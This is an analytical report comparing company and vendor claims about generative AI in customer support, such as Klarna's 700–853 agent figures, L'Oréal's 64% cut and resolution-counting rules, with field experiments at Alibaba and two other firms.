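# AI in customer support: company productivity claims compared with field evidence

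## How customer support work is organised and measured

Customer support workers answer questions from a company's customers and potential customers, such as where a parcel is, why a payment failed or how to return a pair of shoes. The United States had about 2.7 million of these jobs in 2025, with a median wage of $21.53 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Companies use generative AI for this work in two forms. Assist tools suggest replies or diagnoses to a human agent, who decides what to send. Support bots answer customers directly.

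Companies report large gains from AI in customer support, but researchers running experiments inside working support operations have measured much smaller ones. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its support bot did the work of 853 full-time human agents and saved $60 million, though it has also begun recruiting human agents directly from among its customers (CX Dive, 2025). Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that an assist tool shortened human agents' chats at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba by about 1%. All of these reports can be true because the figures count different things and compare them with different baselines.

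### From first message to close

On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, a customer who wants to exchange a coat starts in a chat with a simple bot, which looks up the order and offers solutions from a fixed list. If none of them fits, the customer can go on to a human agent in the same window, and a matching algorithm picks the agent, partly on past performance. The agent serves other customers at the same time, and Ni and colleagues counted an average of 2.68 chats open at once.

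The agent identifies the problem, proposes a remedy allowed by the company's standard procedures, sometimes waits for a seller to approve it, and closes the chat. The average chat lasts a little under eight minutes, about three of which the agent spends on another customer's chat. The customer is then invited to rate the service from one to five. After 38% of chats, the customer contacts support again about the same problem within three days.

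Phone calls follow a similar path. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) describes how callers choose what they need from a recorded menu, and a switch then sends those who want a person to an agent with the right language or training. If no such agent is free, callers wait, and some hang up. At one large US centre, which takes 330,000 to 350,000 calls on a typical weekday, fewer than 3% of calls end that way, according to *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026).

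Automated systems handled much of the work of customer support long before generative AI. Gans and colleagues wrote that in many banks' call centres, callers served themselves through the menu in roughly 80% of calls. So when a company announces that its new bot handles most of its chats, an older bot or a menu may previously have handled some of that work, and readers can't tell how much from the share alone.

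When a support bot handles a conversation, there is one more step, escalation, in which the bot hands the customer to a human agent. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a support bot on Taobao that human agents supervise. An algorithm escalates a chat when the bot cannot solve the problem or the customer sounds frustrated, and the human agent can also step in unprompted.

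### Who employs the agents

A customer who writes to a well-known brand often reaches someone who works for an outsourcing firm. In the survey behind Gartner's *Customer Service Outsourcing Maturity Model* (2024), 84% of participants worked with at least one such firm. One of these firms, Teleperformance, has nearly 490,000 employees and about 1,500 clients, according to its *Integrated Report 2025*.

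Outsourcing affects where a saving shows up. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said of the company's human agents in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, "They're outsourced — they are not employees." Klarna could therefore need hundreds fewer agents without anyone leaving its payroll, and the saving would appear as a smaller bill from suppliers. The agents might also keep their jobs. Klarna's outsourcing partners together employed 200,000 people, and ITPro's *Klarna’s AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* reported that in the short term the agents would work for other clients. A count of layoffs at the client would miss these changes, and national job statistics might too, especially where the agents work abroad.

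Alibaba's human agents in the study by Wang and colleagues were remote gig workers, whom the company paid per chat, with a multiplier for quality. Under a piece rate, an agent who handles chats faster earns more per hour, but the company's cost per chat stays the same until it changes the rate.

### What the measures count

Gans and colleagues estimate that capacity costs, mostly staff, make up 60% to 70% of a call centre's running costs, so managers watch time closely. The usual measure is handle time, the time a contact takes from start to end. On the phone, it covers the conversation and the notes the agent writes afterwards, the definition used in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of phone lines for US food assistance. Handle time falls when agents get better at the job, but also when they hurry people off the line or pass awkward cases to a colleague. In chat, an agent who has three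 chats open and saves a minute on each frees only about one minute of paid time.

Resolutions per hour, the number of customer problems solved per hour of a human agent's work, comes closer to the economic definition of productivity. But it depends on how "solved" is defined. If an agent closes a chat and the customer returns the next day with the same problem, a careless count includes two resolutions instead of one. The measure also depends on the mix of work, since an agent who receives easier contacts solves more per hour with no change in skill.

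Deflection is a cruder measure because it counts every contact that never reaches a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. Companies usually report it as a share of all contacts, and they can raise it by making their phone numbers harder to find.

The resolution rate is the share of contacts that count as solved, and it depends on the counting rule, which the firm selling the bot often writes. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its support bot, Fin. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, and also when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, which it calls an "assumed resolution". It reverses the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation. In a post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a user pointed out that this check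 misses someone who gives up on the chat and sends an email three days later.

Vendors can also change their counting rules. Until May 2026 Zendesk, another seller of support software, included only "verified" resolutions in its automated resolution rate, meaning those with additional signs that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. The rate now also includes "contained" resolutions, in which the bot handled the request and no human agent took part, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If a company has 20 verified and 25 contained resolutions in every 100 conversations, its rate rises from 20% to 45% without any customer getting a better answer. Zendesk warned its clients to expect a rise and still bills only for verified resolutions. It is recalculating up to two years of history, so a client's own dashboard stays consistent, but a figure the client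 published in April is not comparable with one from June. Gladly, a vendor with its own product to sell, notes in *What is deflection rate?* that contained conversations, as it defines them, include customers who gave up.

Repeat contact, meaning the same customer returning about the same problem within a set number of days, is harder to make look better than it should, but the rate depends on how many days are counted. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 43% within seven days, while the other Alibaba study found 38% within three days. The samples also differ, so the gap isn't evidence of a change in service. The rate also falls when customers give up or return through a channel that the company doesn't connect to the first contact.

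Customers can also rate a chat from one to five, but only 15% of chats in one Alibaba study and 17% in the other received a rating. Ratings can rise because the conversation went more smoothly, even if the outcome stayed the same. Ni and colleagues found this pattern, with better ratings when agents used the assist tool but no detectable change in repeat contact. The tool helped agents reply faster but gave them no new authority to grant refunds.

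The last measure, the full-time equivalent, is the one that appears in headlines. It expresses an amount of work as the number of full-time staff needed to do it, so it is a calculation rather than a headcount. Suppose a bot closes 1,000 contacts a day. If the company counts each as ten minutes of work, the average for its human agents, and a full-time agent works seven hours a day, the bot does the work of about 24 people. If the bot mostly takes routine contacts that human agents used to finish in four minutes, the figure is closer to ten. If agents keep two chats open at once, either figure halves.

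### A hundred contacts

An invented example compares several of these measures. A company's support bot answers 100 customers and hands 40 of them to human agents. The vendor uses a rule like Intercom's, and the other 60 conversations go as follows.

| What happens | Contacts | Deflection | Vendor's resolution | Lasting resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot's answer works | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
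| The answer fails; the customer reopens the same chat | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The answer fails; the customer phones or emails | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The answer fails; the customer gives up | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The customer leaves before any answer | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 44 | 30 |

The company can truthfully report 60% deflection and a 44% resolution rate, even though the bot has solved the problems of only 30 customers for good. An analyst who excludes everyone who came back, by whatever route, would still count 36, because the six people who gave up after a bad answer cannot be distinguished from people the bot helped. If the 18 who returned all end up with human agents, those agents will handle 58 contacts rather than 40.

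Few checks of this kind are public. In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one client reported going through 100 real tickets and finding that about 30% had not been resolved automatically after all. This was one annoyed user's hand count of automatic email replies, so it shows that the problem exists but gives little indication of its size.

In the invented example, 18 of the bot's 60 customers came back, or 30%, which doesn't show that the bot is bad, since human agents at Alibaba had a higher rate. But that comparison is unfair to the human agents, because a bot tends to keep the easy contacts and pass on the hard ones. After a bot arrives, agents' average handle time may rise and their ratings fall even though they are working the same way as before. A fair comparison requires knowing how human agents would have done with the same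 60 customers, which can't be measured from the bot's own conversations.

### Assist tools and support bots

The example would look different with an assist tool. Alibaba's assist tool shows its suggestions only to the human agent, who can send one with a click, edit it or ignore it. Every contact still needs an agent, so any saving is in minutes per contact, and the agent can catch a bad suggestion before the customer sees it. A support bot can save the agent the whole contact, but its mistakes go straight to the customer. Deflection therefore applies to bots but not to assist tools.

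Companies often use AI both to assist agents and to answer customers directly, which makes vague claims about "our AI" hard to interpret. Klarna's chief executive told CBS News that the company already had a "co-pilot" for its agents before it launched its support bot. A single system can also combine the two uses, as in the supervised bot that Wang and colleagues studied. Results for one use are weak evidence about the other.

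### What would have happened anyway

Most company figures compare a period before the AI was introduced with a period after it, but other things change in between. For example, the season changes, the company withdraws a faulty product or rewrites its phone menu, and new staff learn the job. Comparing spending with a budget has a similar weakness, because the baseline is a forecast. Klarna's early figure of $40 million in savings came from this kind of comparison.

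A comparison group separates the AI's effect from other changes. Agents (or customers) in this group go through the same weeks without the AI, and the estimated effect is the change in the group with it minus the change in the group without it. If chats shorten by a minute among agents with the tool and by forty seconds among agents without it, the estimated effect is a reduction of twenty seconds.

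In the Alibaba data, the average chat among agents with the assist tool fell from 534 seconds to 508 over the experiment, a drop of 5%. Measured against the comparison group, the effect was the 1.1% mentioned earlier. Some of the gap arises because the two calculations average the chats differently, but most of these agents had also been in the job for only four or five months and would probably have got faster without the tool.

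Agents who get a new tool have to resemble the agents they are compared with, and random assignment is the most reliable way to ensure this. If managers choose who gets the tool, they might pick their most enthusiastic staff or a struggling team, and the result would reflect who was chosen as well as the tool's effect. Alibaba split 5,940 new agents by ID number, giving 2,895 the assist tool and leaving 3,045 without it, and Ni and colleagues checked that the two groups looked alike beforehand.

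Agents who are randomly assigned a tool do not always use it. Agents drew on the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The effect of access is the average effect of being given the tool, whether or not an agent uses it, which is what a manager who buys the tool will get. The effect of use is the effect on those who use the tool because they were given it. Researchers estimate it roughly by dividing the effect of access by the rate of use. For example, if access shortens chats by 1% and agents use the tool in a quarter of them, the effect of use is about 4%. This works only if having the tool on the screen has no effect when the agent ignores it.

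Many companies will not randomise access to a tool but do introduce it team by team, so researchers can compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. Researchers must assume that both groups' performance would have changed in parallel without the tool, which they can check only for the months before the rollout. If the company began with teams that were already improving, the estimate will be too high. Comparing late teams with early ones that already have the tool can also mislead if its effect grows with practice.

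Alibaba launched the assist tool for all its agents on February 20, 2024, the day after its four-week experiment finished. That left no comparison group, so the experiment cannot show any effect that takes longer than a month to appear, including any change in how many agents the company needs.

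## What companies say AI has done for their customer support

In February 2024, a month after launching a support bot built on OpenAI's models, Klarna published its first results. The press release, which appears in full in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, made these claims about customer support:

- The bot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
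- It was doing the work of 700 full-time agents.
- Customers resolved their errands in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 minutes before.
- Repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, which Klarna attributed to the bot's accuracy.
- Customers were as satisfied with the bot as with human agents.
- Klarna estimated that the bot would improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

Fortune (2024) reported the main figures the next day. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting OpenAI's products to other businesses, reproduces the list word for word. Both got the numbers from Klarna, so the figure of 700 agents comes from a single measurement even though it appears in several places.

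### The later versions

Klarna has since updated two of these claims, the number of agents and the money saved.

| Date | Work of full-time agents | Saving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 | $40 million, expected for 2024 | Press release |
| March 2025 | 800 | More than $39 million over the past year | Prospectus |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million, no period given | Earnings call |

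The middle row comes from Klarna's prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business to investors before selling shares to the public, as reported in American Banker's *Klarna files for long-awaited U.S. IPO*. The last row comes from Siemiatkowski's presentation on Klarna's first earnings call as a public company, about six months after Klarna started hiring human agents again.

Even the starting point of the increase is unclear. Customer Experience Dive reported that the figure rose from 700 at the beginning of 2025, but the prospectus already put it at 800 in March of that year. On the call, Siemiatkowski said only that the bot "used to do" about 700 jobs.

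In his opening remarks on the next earnings call, in February 2026, he gave neither figure and instead cited revenue per employee, which had reached $1.24 million (Klarna, *KLAR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*). If Klarna's support agents all work for outside suppliers, as he told CBS News in 2024, replacing them with a bot does not change that ratio. Fortune (2026) was still using the older figure of 800 agents that month.

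### Checking the 700 agents

Klarna did not publish how it calculated the 700-agent figure, but its other figures allow a rough check. A full-time agent works about 160 hours a month, so 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Yet Klarna said that customers used to need 11 minutes to resolve an errand. If the bot had saved an agent 11 minutes in every conversation, it would have been doing the work of about 2,600 agents.

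So the 700 is modest by the standard of Klarna's own time figures, and anyone who multiplied the number of conversations by 11 minutes would overstate the saved labour almost fourfold. There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- **Agents handle several chats at once.** An agent would need to keep nearly four chats open to get from 11 minutes down to 2.9. At Alibaba's average of 2.68 open chats, the labour per chat would be about 4.1 minutes, so this probably accounts for much of the gap but not all of it.
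- **The 11 minutes may include waiting.** Klarna described how long customers took to resolve an errand, which could include time in a queue, when no agent is working on the problem.
- **The bot may get the easy chats.** A question about a due date might take an agent two minutes, while a disputed payment might take twenty.
- **Some conversations may not have replaced anything.** Klarna's bot also tells customers their balance, their payment schedule and how much they can spend. Some people may ask it things that they would never have asked an agent.

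The last possibility could explain the whole gap on its own. If each chat took 11 minutes of labour, 700 agents could handle about 610,000 chats a month, or 27% of the 2.3 million the bot handled. Klarna's figures therefore fit a bot that replaced either a short human chat every time or a long one about a quarter of the time. These two bots would affect a company's staffing quite differently if the number of conversations doubled.

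Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. A reduction of 700 from 3,000 is 23%, although the bot was handling two-thirds of the chats. If the remaining 2,300 agents only answered the other third, they would be spending about 19 minutes of labour on each chat. More likely, they also answer phone calls and emails, which the two-thirds figure leaves out, and the chats they still get are harder than average. In either case, a bot that handles two-thirds of a company's chats may do less than a quarter of its support work.

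In 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the bot was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, work that about 800 people used to do, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. That is 5.9 minutes of labour per errand, twice the 2024 figure. Taken literally, the bot was handling 43% fewer contacts than in its first month but replacing 14% more labour.

Most likely, an errand and a conversation are different units, since a customer might open two or three conversations about one refund. If the first month's 2.3 million conversations had also covered about 1.3 million errands, the original claim would work out to 5.2 minutes per errand, close to the later figure. The bot may also have taken on harder work. At launch it could not tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service, and Siemiatkowski has described its work as expanding since then. Klarna hasn't published enough to distinguish between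 these explanations.

The rise from 700 to 853 also doesn't mean that the bot improved. Klarna had 114 million active users in the third quarter of 2025, 32% more than a year earlier. If support contacts grow with users, a bot that handled the same share of the same kinds of questions would replace more agents every year. The increase from 700 to 853 is 22% over 21 months, less than the growth in users over the last 12 of those months.

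### Savings per agent

Dividing each saving by the matching number of agents gives about $57,000 per agent in February 2024, $49,000 in the prospectus and $70,000 in November 2025. An American support worker on the median wage of $21.53 an hour earns about $41,000 for the same 1,920 hours a year. An outsourcing firm's fees also have to cover managers, offices, training and profit, so all three figures are possible. They would look high if most of the agents worked in lower-wage countries.

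Klarna expected to save $40 million in 2024, and its prospectus later reported savings of more than $39 million. This counts in Klarna's favour, because companies often announce a forecast and never return to it. However, the forecast measured savings against Klarna's own budget, and if the prospectus figure uses the same method, a budget set too high would inflate both. The newsletter Fintech Takes noted that Klarna's customer service and operations costs were already falling before the bot's launch, so the savings could be overstated if the budget did not fully account for that trend.

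The $60 million is harder to interpret because Siemiatkowski gave no period for it on the earnings call. If it is an annual figure, the saving per agent rose by 44% from the prospectus, and Klarna has not explained why. If it is the total since launch, about $39 million of it was saved in 2024, leaving $21 million for the first nine months of 2025. That would be $28 million a year, or about $33,000 per agent, a third less than in the prospectus.

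It is also unclear whether any of these savings are net of the bot's cost. Siemiatkowski's explanation to CBS News covered only payments to customer service suppliers, but the press release called the $40 million a "profit improvement", which should already allow for what Klarna pays to run the bot. The difference could be large. If Klarna had bought its bot at Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolution, and all 2.3 million conversations a month had counted as resolved, the bill would have been about $27 million a year, leaving $13 million of the $40 million. Klarna built its bot with OpenAI and may pay far less.

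### Speed, repeat contacts and ratings

Klarna has not updated its other claims in the same way. In May 2025 a spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that the bot had improved response times by 82% and reduced repeat issues by 25% since launch. Both figures match the original press release, which reported a fall from 11 minutes to 2, or 82%, and the same 25% reduction. It seems likely that Klarna was still quoting measurements from the bot's first month, although performance might have stayed exactly the same for 15 months.

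By 2025, though, the wording around the numbers had changed. The time customers took to resolve an errand, as the 2024 release put it, was now called "response times." Two-thirds of customer service chats had become two-thirds of all customer inquiries, which would also include phone calls and emails. A spokesperson or reporter may have made these changes by mistake, but each makes the claim sound broader or better than the original.

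The time saving is the most believable of the three claims, because a bot answers immediately and isn't slowed by handling several customers at the same time. But if the bot gets easier questions than human agents do, part of the nine-minute gap between its chats and theirs would remain even if a person answered those questions.

The 25% drop in repeat inquiries has the same problem. Klarna also did not say what the rate was before or over how many days it counted repeat inquiries. If the rate started at 38%, as at Alibaba, a 25% drop would bring it to about 29%, which is a real improvement, but more than one customer in four would still come back. The bot had also been live for only a month, so customers who used it in the last few days had hardly any time to return. Klarna might have allowed for this by using a short window, but then the figure would miss people who came back later.

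Klarna's claim that satisfaction with its bot is "on par" with human agents is weaker evidence than it sounds, because agents' ratings may fall once the bot takes the simple questions and leaves them the disputes. The bot could then match the agents' lower ratings while doing worse than they used to on the same simple questions. To rule this out, Klarna would need to compare ratings for the same type of question, or compare the bot's ratings with agents' ratings from before the launch. At the third-quarter 2025 results, Klarna again called satisfaction "on-par", and Siemiatkowski cited a net promoter score of 73, a measure of how willing customers are to recommend a company. That score covers everything Klarna does, and customers mostly use Klarna to pay for things.

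### Companies that sell support bots

Klarna built its bot for its own customers, but most companies buy one from a vendor. The vendor's resolution rate is usually the main number they see before they sign. The number of resolutions often determines the bill too, because vendors such as Intercom charge for each one.

Charging this way appeals to buyers because they pay nothing when the bot fails and hands the customer to a human agent. But the vendor decides what counts as a resolution. Intercom, for example, charges for "assumed resolutions" whether the customer was satisfied or gave up. A stricter definition would lower both the advertised resolution rate and the vendor's income.

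In the invented example of 100 customers, the vendor would bill $43.56 for 44 resolutions, and 30 customers would have had their problems solved for good. At the median American wage, $43.56 pays for about two hours of an agent's time, or four minutes for each of those 30 customers. The client therefore saves money only if its agents would have spent more than four minutes on each of them. An hour of an agent's time costs the client more than the wage, which lowers the threshold, but the result still depends heavily on whether the bot is taking four-minute problems or one-minute ones.

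Billing also gives vendors a reason to count resolutions strictly, since clients check invoices more carefully than advertisements. Zendesk, for example, loosened the rule for its reported rate in 2026 but not for its bills, so a client's dashboard can show 45% while its invoice covers 20 of every 100 conversations. A buyer comparing vendors would learn more from billed resolutions divided by all conversations than from the advertised rate, although even billed resolutions can include customers who gave up.

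A published rate also needs a stated denominator, which might be every contact the company receives, every chat, or only the chats in which the bot tried to answer. Leaving out customers who immediately ask for a person can raise the rate. For example, if 100 customers open a chat, 30 immediately ask for a human agent, and the bot resolves 35 of the other 70, the vendor could report either 35% or 50%. If the company also received 100 phone calls, the bot resolved 17.5% of all contacts.

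Average rates are hard to use even when the definition is clear, because clients differ. The same bot will get a higher rate at a clothing shop whose customers mostly ask where their parcel is than at an insurer whose customers are disputing claims. A vendor can therefore raise its average by signing up more clothing shops, without improving its product.

### A customer success story: L'Oréal

Vendors and their clients also publicise individual results, and one of the largest recent ones comes from the cosmetics company L'Oréal. Its AI tools cut average case handling time by 64% across 25 North American brands, from seven minutes to about two and a half, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

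L'Oréal uses AI both to help its human agents and to answer customers directly, two uses that companies tend to mix together. Its agents, called advisers, have an assist tool that carries out tasks in the company's systems. Giving a customer a discount code used to take an adviser 10 minutes and about 15 screens. Now the adviser types a request and the AI generates the code in about a minute. On the websites of its brands YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, a support bot checks who the shopper is, looks up the parcel and answers questions about the order, using only wording the company has approved in advance.

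The discount code example makes a gain of this size easier to believe. L'Oréal's tool removes minutes of clicking, while Alibaba's suggested what to write, which is only part of an agent's work, so the time it could save was limited. But if a discount code request fell from 10 minutes to one and nothing else changed, these requests would have to make up half of all cases to reduce the average by four and a half minutes. The tool must also save time on other tasks, or something else changed in the same period.

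Going through fifteen screens to generate a discount code is also a very poor starting point. L'Oréal could probably have saved much of that time with an ordinary button for it. This hardly matters to L'Oréal, which saves the time either way, but it matters a lot to anyone using the 64% to predict what the same AI would do elsewhere, because a company whose software already works well has much less to gain.

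The support bot also makes the average harder to interpret. Order status requests tend to be quick to answer, so if the bot takes them away from advisers, the advisers' remaining cases should be slower on average. The improvement on similar cases might then be even larger than 64%. If the average includes the bot's own cases, the improvement for advisers is smaller. L'Oréal's target is for the bot to automate 60% of order status requests. This is clearer than most targets because it names the type of request, but it could be misread as 60% of all contacts. If order status requests were a quarter of all contacts, the target would amount to 15% of the total.

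Vendors and their clients also publicise the good results, and readers can't detect this selection from any single success story. If a tool cut handling time by 10% on average across 100 clients, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between clients, the best result would typically be a cut of nearly 50%, even if nobody exaggerated. The next buyer should still expect a cut of about 10%.

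### How much weight the claims deserve

Company figures are good evidence that people use these systems on a large scale. Klarna's bot held millions of conversations in its first month, and nobody has given a reason to doubt the count. The figures are also reasonable evidence that the systems raise productivity, though not of the size of the gain. Klarna's bot very likely saved some labour, since Klarna says it reduced what it buys from its suppliers, and L'Oréal's advisers very likely became faster at issuing discount codes.

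The companies' claims are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is, mainly because they have no comparison group. For a company of Klarna's size, a comparison group would have cost little. Sending a random 1% of the bot's customers to human agents for a month would have given it a group of 23,000, enough to measure a repeat contact rate of around 30% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Answering them would have taken 7 full-time agents if a chat takes 2.9 minutes of labour, or 26 if it takes 11. The test would have shown what share of repeat contacts the bot prevents, how its ratings compare with those of human agents on the same questions, and how much human time each conversation replaces. Klarna may have run a test like this internally, since large technology companies often do, but its public figures don't come from one.

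Companies also choose which numbers to publish and when. Klarna has updated only the two claims whose figures went up. It was preparing to go public during most of this period, and Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that she wondered how much of the reported saving was about managing appearances for the listing. Siemiatkowski has said that Klarna published the figures to make policymakers aware of what was already happening to these jobs. Klarna could have had both motives.

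There are still good reasons to take such figures seriously. Companies have data that outsiders lack, including every conversation and supplier invoice. Klarna also knows who is asking for help in its app, so it could see whether the same person comes back. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes the prospectus figures of 800 agents and $39 million somewhat more credible than a number from a press release, although they could still rest on a favourable baseline. Klarna's figure of 700 agents was also well below what its own handling times would have supported.

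The strongest reason to pay attention to company announcements is that they appear sooner than experiments. Researchers need months or years to negotiate access to a company, run an experiment and publish the results. Alibaba's experiment on its assist tool ended in February 2024, the same month as Klarna's announcement, but Ni and colleagues didn't publish their paper until 2026. AI models improved a great deal in between. L'Oréal's tool acts inside the company's systems, which Alibaba's tool did not do. If tools like L'Oréal's do save more than half of an agent's time, the evidence will appear in company announcements well before it appears in experiments, alongside many claimed gains that would be smaller under a proper comparison.

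## Field experiments on AI that advises human agents

Three research teams have measured the effects of assist tools in working support operations by comparing agents who had a tool with agents who did not. At a software company, agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour. At a meal delivery company they replied 22% faster, and at Alibaba their chats were 1.1% shorter. All of these gains are far smaller than the 64% cut in handling time that L'Oréal reported, and the gap between 15% and 1.1% also needs explaining.

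### The companies and their tools

The first large study was *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), published in revised form in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025. It covers about 5,170 agents who solve technical problems by chat at an unnamed Fortune 500 company that sells business software. A chat took about 40 minutes before the company introduced the AI tool, according to CMSWire. The tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. It suggested replies during chats and linked to internal documents. Its developers had trained it on millions of the company's successful and unsuccessful conversations, so its suggestions drew on what the best agents had written.

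*Generative AI Can Boost Productivity Without Replacing Workers* (Savchuk, 2023) reports that the company introduced the tool in phases between November 2020 and February 2021. Keegan's *Finally, hard data on a real-world AI business use case* describes a longer rollout of eight months. About 1,300 agents got access, and the rest served as the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, call the evidence "quasi-experimental" because the company did not assign access at random. Agents who got the tool were already faster than the others before the rollout.

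Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, came closer to a randomized experiment. Their partner, which they call Company X, gave an AI tool to its 138 chat agents on staggered dates from January 18, 2021, and told each agent only the day before. Zhang and Narayandas found no reliable link between an agent's start date and their experience, workload or reply speed, although a check on 138 people can miss moderate differences. The data cover more than 250,000 conversations from December 2020 to November 2021. Every agent had the tool by the end, so the comparison group shrank over the year.

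Alibaba's trial had the cleanest design, because the company split agents by ID number. It ran from January 23 to February 19, 2024. The 5,940 agents all had less than a year in the job and made up 15.6% of Taobao's official agents. They handled 2.56 million chats during the trial and the four weeks before it. The tool used Alibaba's own Qwen models and wrote two lines for the agent, one identifying the customer's problem and one proposing a next step.

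### How much faster agents worked

The size of the gain at the software company depends heavily on what the agents are compared with. CMSWire reported that agents with the tool handled about 2.5 chats an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 handled by agents who never had it. But the agents with the tool were already handling 2.0 an hour before they got it, so they improved by 25%. After adjusting for how agents would have done without the tool, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 13.8%. The later version of *Generative AI at Work* puts the gain at 15%, and some forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy start from either the 13.8% or the 15% figure.

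Stanford HAI's *Will Generative AI Make You More Productive at Work* (2023) attributes the gain in resolutions per hour to shorter chats, more chats open at once and a higher share of problems solved. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) cites an 8.5% fall in chat time from the same study. If agents had kept the same number of chats open, this would have let them finish about 9% more chats per hour. The remaining gain of about 5% would have to come from the other two sources.

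Zhang and Narayandas instead measured the time agents take to answer each message. Their main estimate is that the tool cut this time by 22%. Two alternative methods in their appendix give cuts of roughly 16% and 33%, so the reduction is well supported but its size is uncertain. Faster replies also don't translate directly into less labour, because agents with the tool sent more messages per conversation. The researchers suggest that quicker answers encouraged customers to write back more.

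At Alibaba, access to the tool cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9% (about 3 seconds out of 36) and the length of the whole chat by 1.1% (about 5 seconds out of 466). The 1.1% estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction anywhere from 0.1% to 2.1%.

This is a small saving even at Alibaba's scale. Ni and colleagues report about 400,000 after-sales chat requests a day. If all of them reached human agents who kept 2.68 chats open at once, handling them would take about 2,800 full-time agents working seven-hour days. A 1.1% saving would free about 30 of those agents.

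| | Software company | Meal delivery company | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | From late 2020 | December 2020 to November 2021 | January to February 2024 |
| Agents | About 5,170 | 138 | 5,940 |
| Typical contact | Technical problem, about 40 minutes | Deliveries, complaints, cancellations | Refunds and exchanges, under 8 minutes |
| Who got the tool first | Chosen in phases | Staggered dates, close to random | Random, by ID number |
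| Main effect of access | 15% more resolutions per hour | 22% faster replies | 1.1% shorter chats |

### From the effect of use to the effect of access

All three companies let their agents ignore the tool, and at Alibaba most agents did so most of the time. About 18% of those with access never used a suggestion, while 6% used one in every chat. The 1.1% average therefore includes many chats in which the agent did not use the tool.

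Ni and colleagues also estimated the effect of use, which is a 4.1% cut in chat length. The two figures are connected as follows:

1. Agents with access used a suggestion in 28.7% of their chats on an average day. After adjusting for differences between agents and days, Ni and colleagues estimate that access raised use by 25.4 percentage points. Agents without access could not use the tool, so their rate was zero.
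2. The effect of use compares using the tool in every chat with using it in none. It is −0.042 on the logarithmic scale that the researchers use for time, which is a cut of 4.1%.
3. Access moved agents only about a quarter of the way from none to all. Multiplying −0.042 by 0.254 gives −0.011, or a cut of 1.1%.

The researchers estimated the effect of use by dividing the effect of access by the change in use. The same calculation converts the 7.9% effect of access on identification time into the 27.6% effect of use.

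The 28.7% figure is higher than the "about a fifth of chats" given earlier because it averages daily rates, so a quiet day counts as much as a busy one. Agents used the tool less when they had more chats open, and it appeared in only 21.5% of all chats.

The 4.1% estimate describes agents who chose to use the tool, in the chats where they chose to use it, so a manager should not expect the same effect from requiring it in every chat. Newer and lower-rated agents used it more, and they also had the most to gain.

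The calculation also assumes that access does nothing for an agent who ignores the suggestions. Ni and colleagues tested this on agents who had the tool but never used it, and found no statistically significant effects. The test is convincing for identification time, because these agents were no faster than the comparison group. It is less convincing for the other outcomes. Chat length fell by 0.8% among agents who never used the tool, compared with 1.1% for everyone with access, and their ratings rose by 0.039 points, compared with 0.042. The changes among agents who never used the tool could easily be due to chance, but they could also be real.

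The tool may have helped agents in ways the researchers didn't count as use, because they counted a suggestion as used only if the agent sent it or copied it into the chat box. An agent who read the diagnosis and typed a reply from scratch counted as not using the tool. If many agents did this, the true effect of each use is smaller than 4.1%. The effect of access doesn't depend on the assumption that only counted uses helped, so it is the safer number to apply to other settings.

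### What customers got

At Alibaba, access to the tool raised the average customer rating slightly, by 0.042 points from 3.46, and cut the share of ratings of one or two by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. But the share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days did not change from its starting rate of 38%. The estimate rules out a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, so the tool almost certainly did not solve many more problems.

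With the tool, agents replied faster and sent more messages relative to the customer, including late in the chat, when the tool was no longer making suggestions. Customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often just agreed. Agents spent as long typing as before.

Zhang and Narayandas found the same difference between how customers felt during a conversation and what the conversation achieved. The tool raised the closing sentiment score of customers' messages by about 0.45, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The improvement was larger when customers wanted to cancel a subscription. When one customer was leaving because of dietary restrictions, the tool prompted the agent to offer a plan with low-fat options instead of a discount.

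The tool sped up replies to repeat complaints more than replies in any other type of conversation, but customers' sentiment barely improved. Agents could not fix the causes of many of these complaints through chat. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries after a new fulfilment centre opened. The tool helped the agent find the cause and the agent offered credits, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution".

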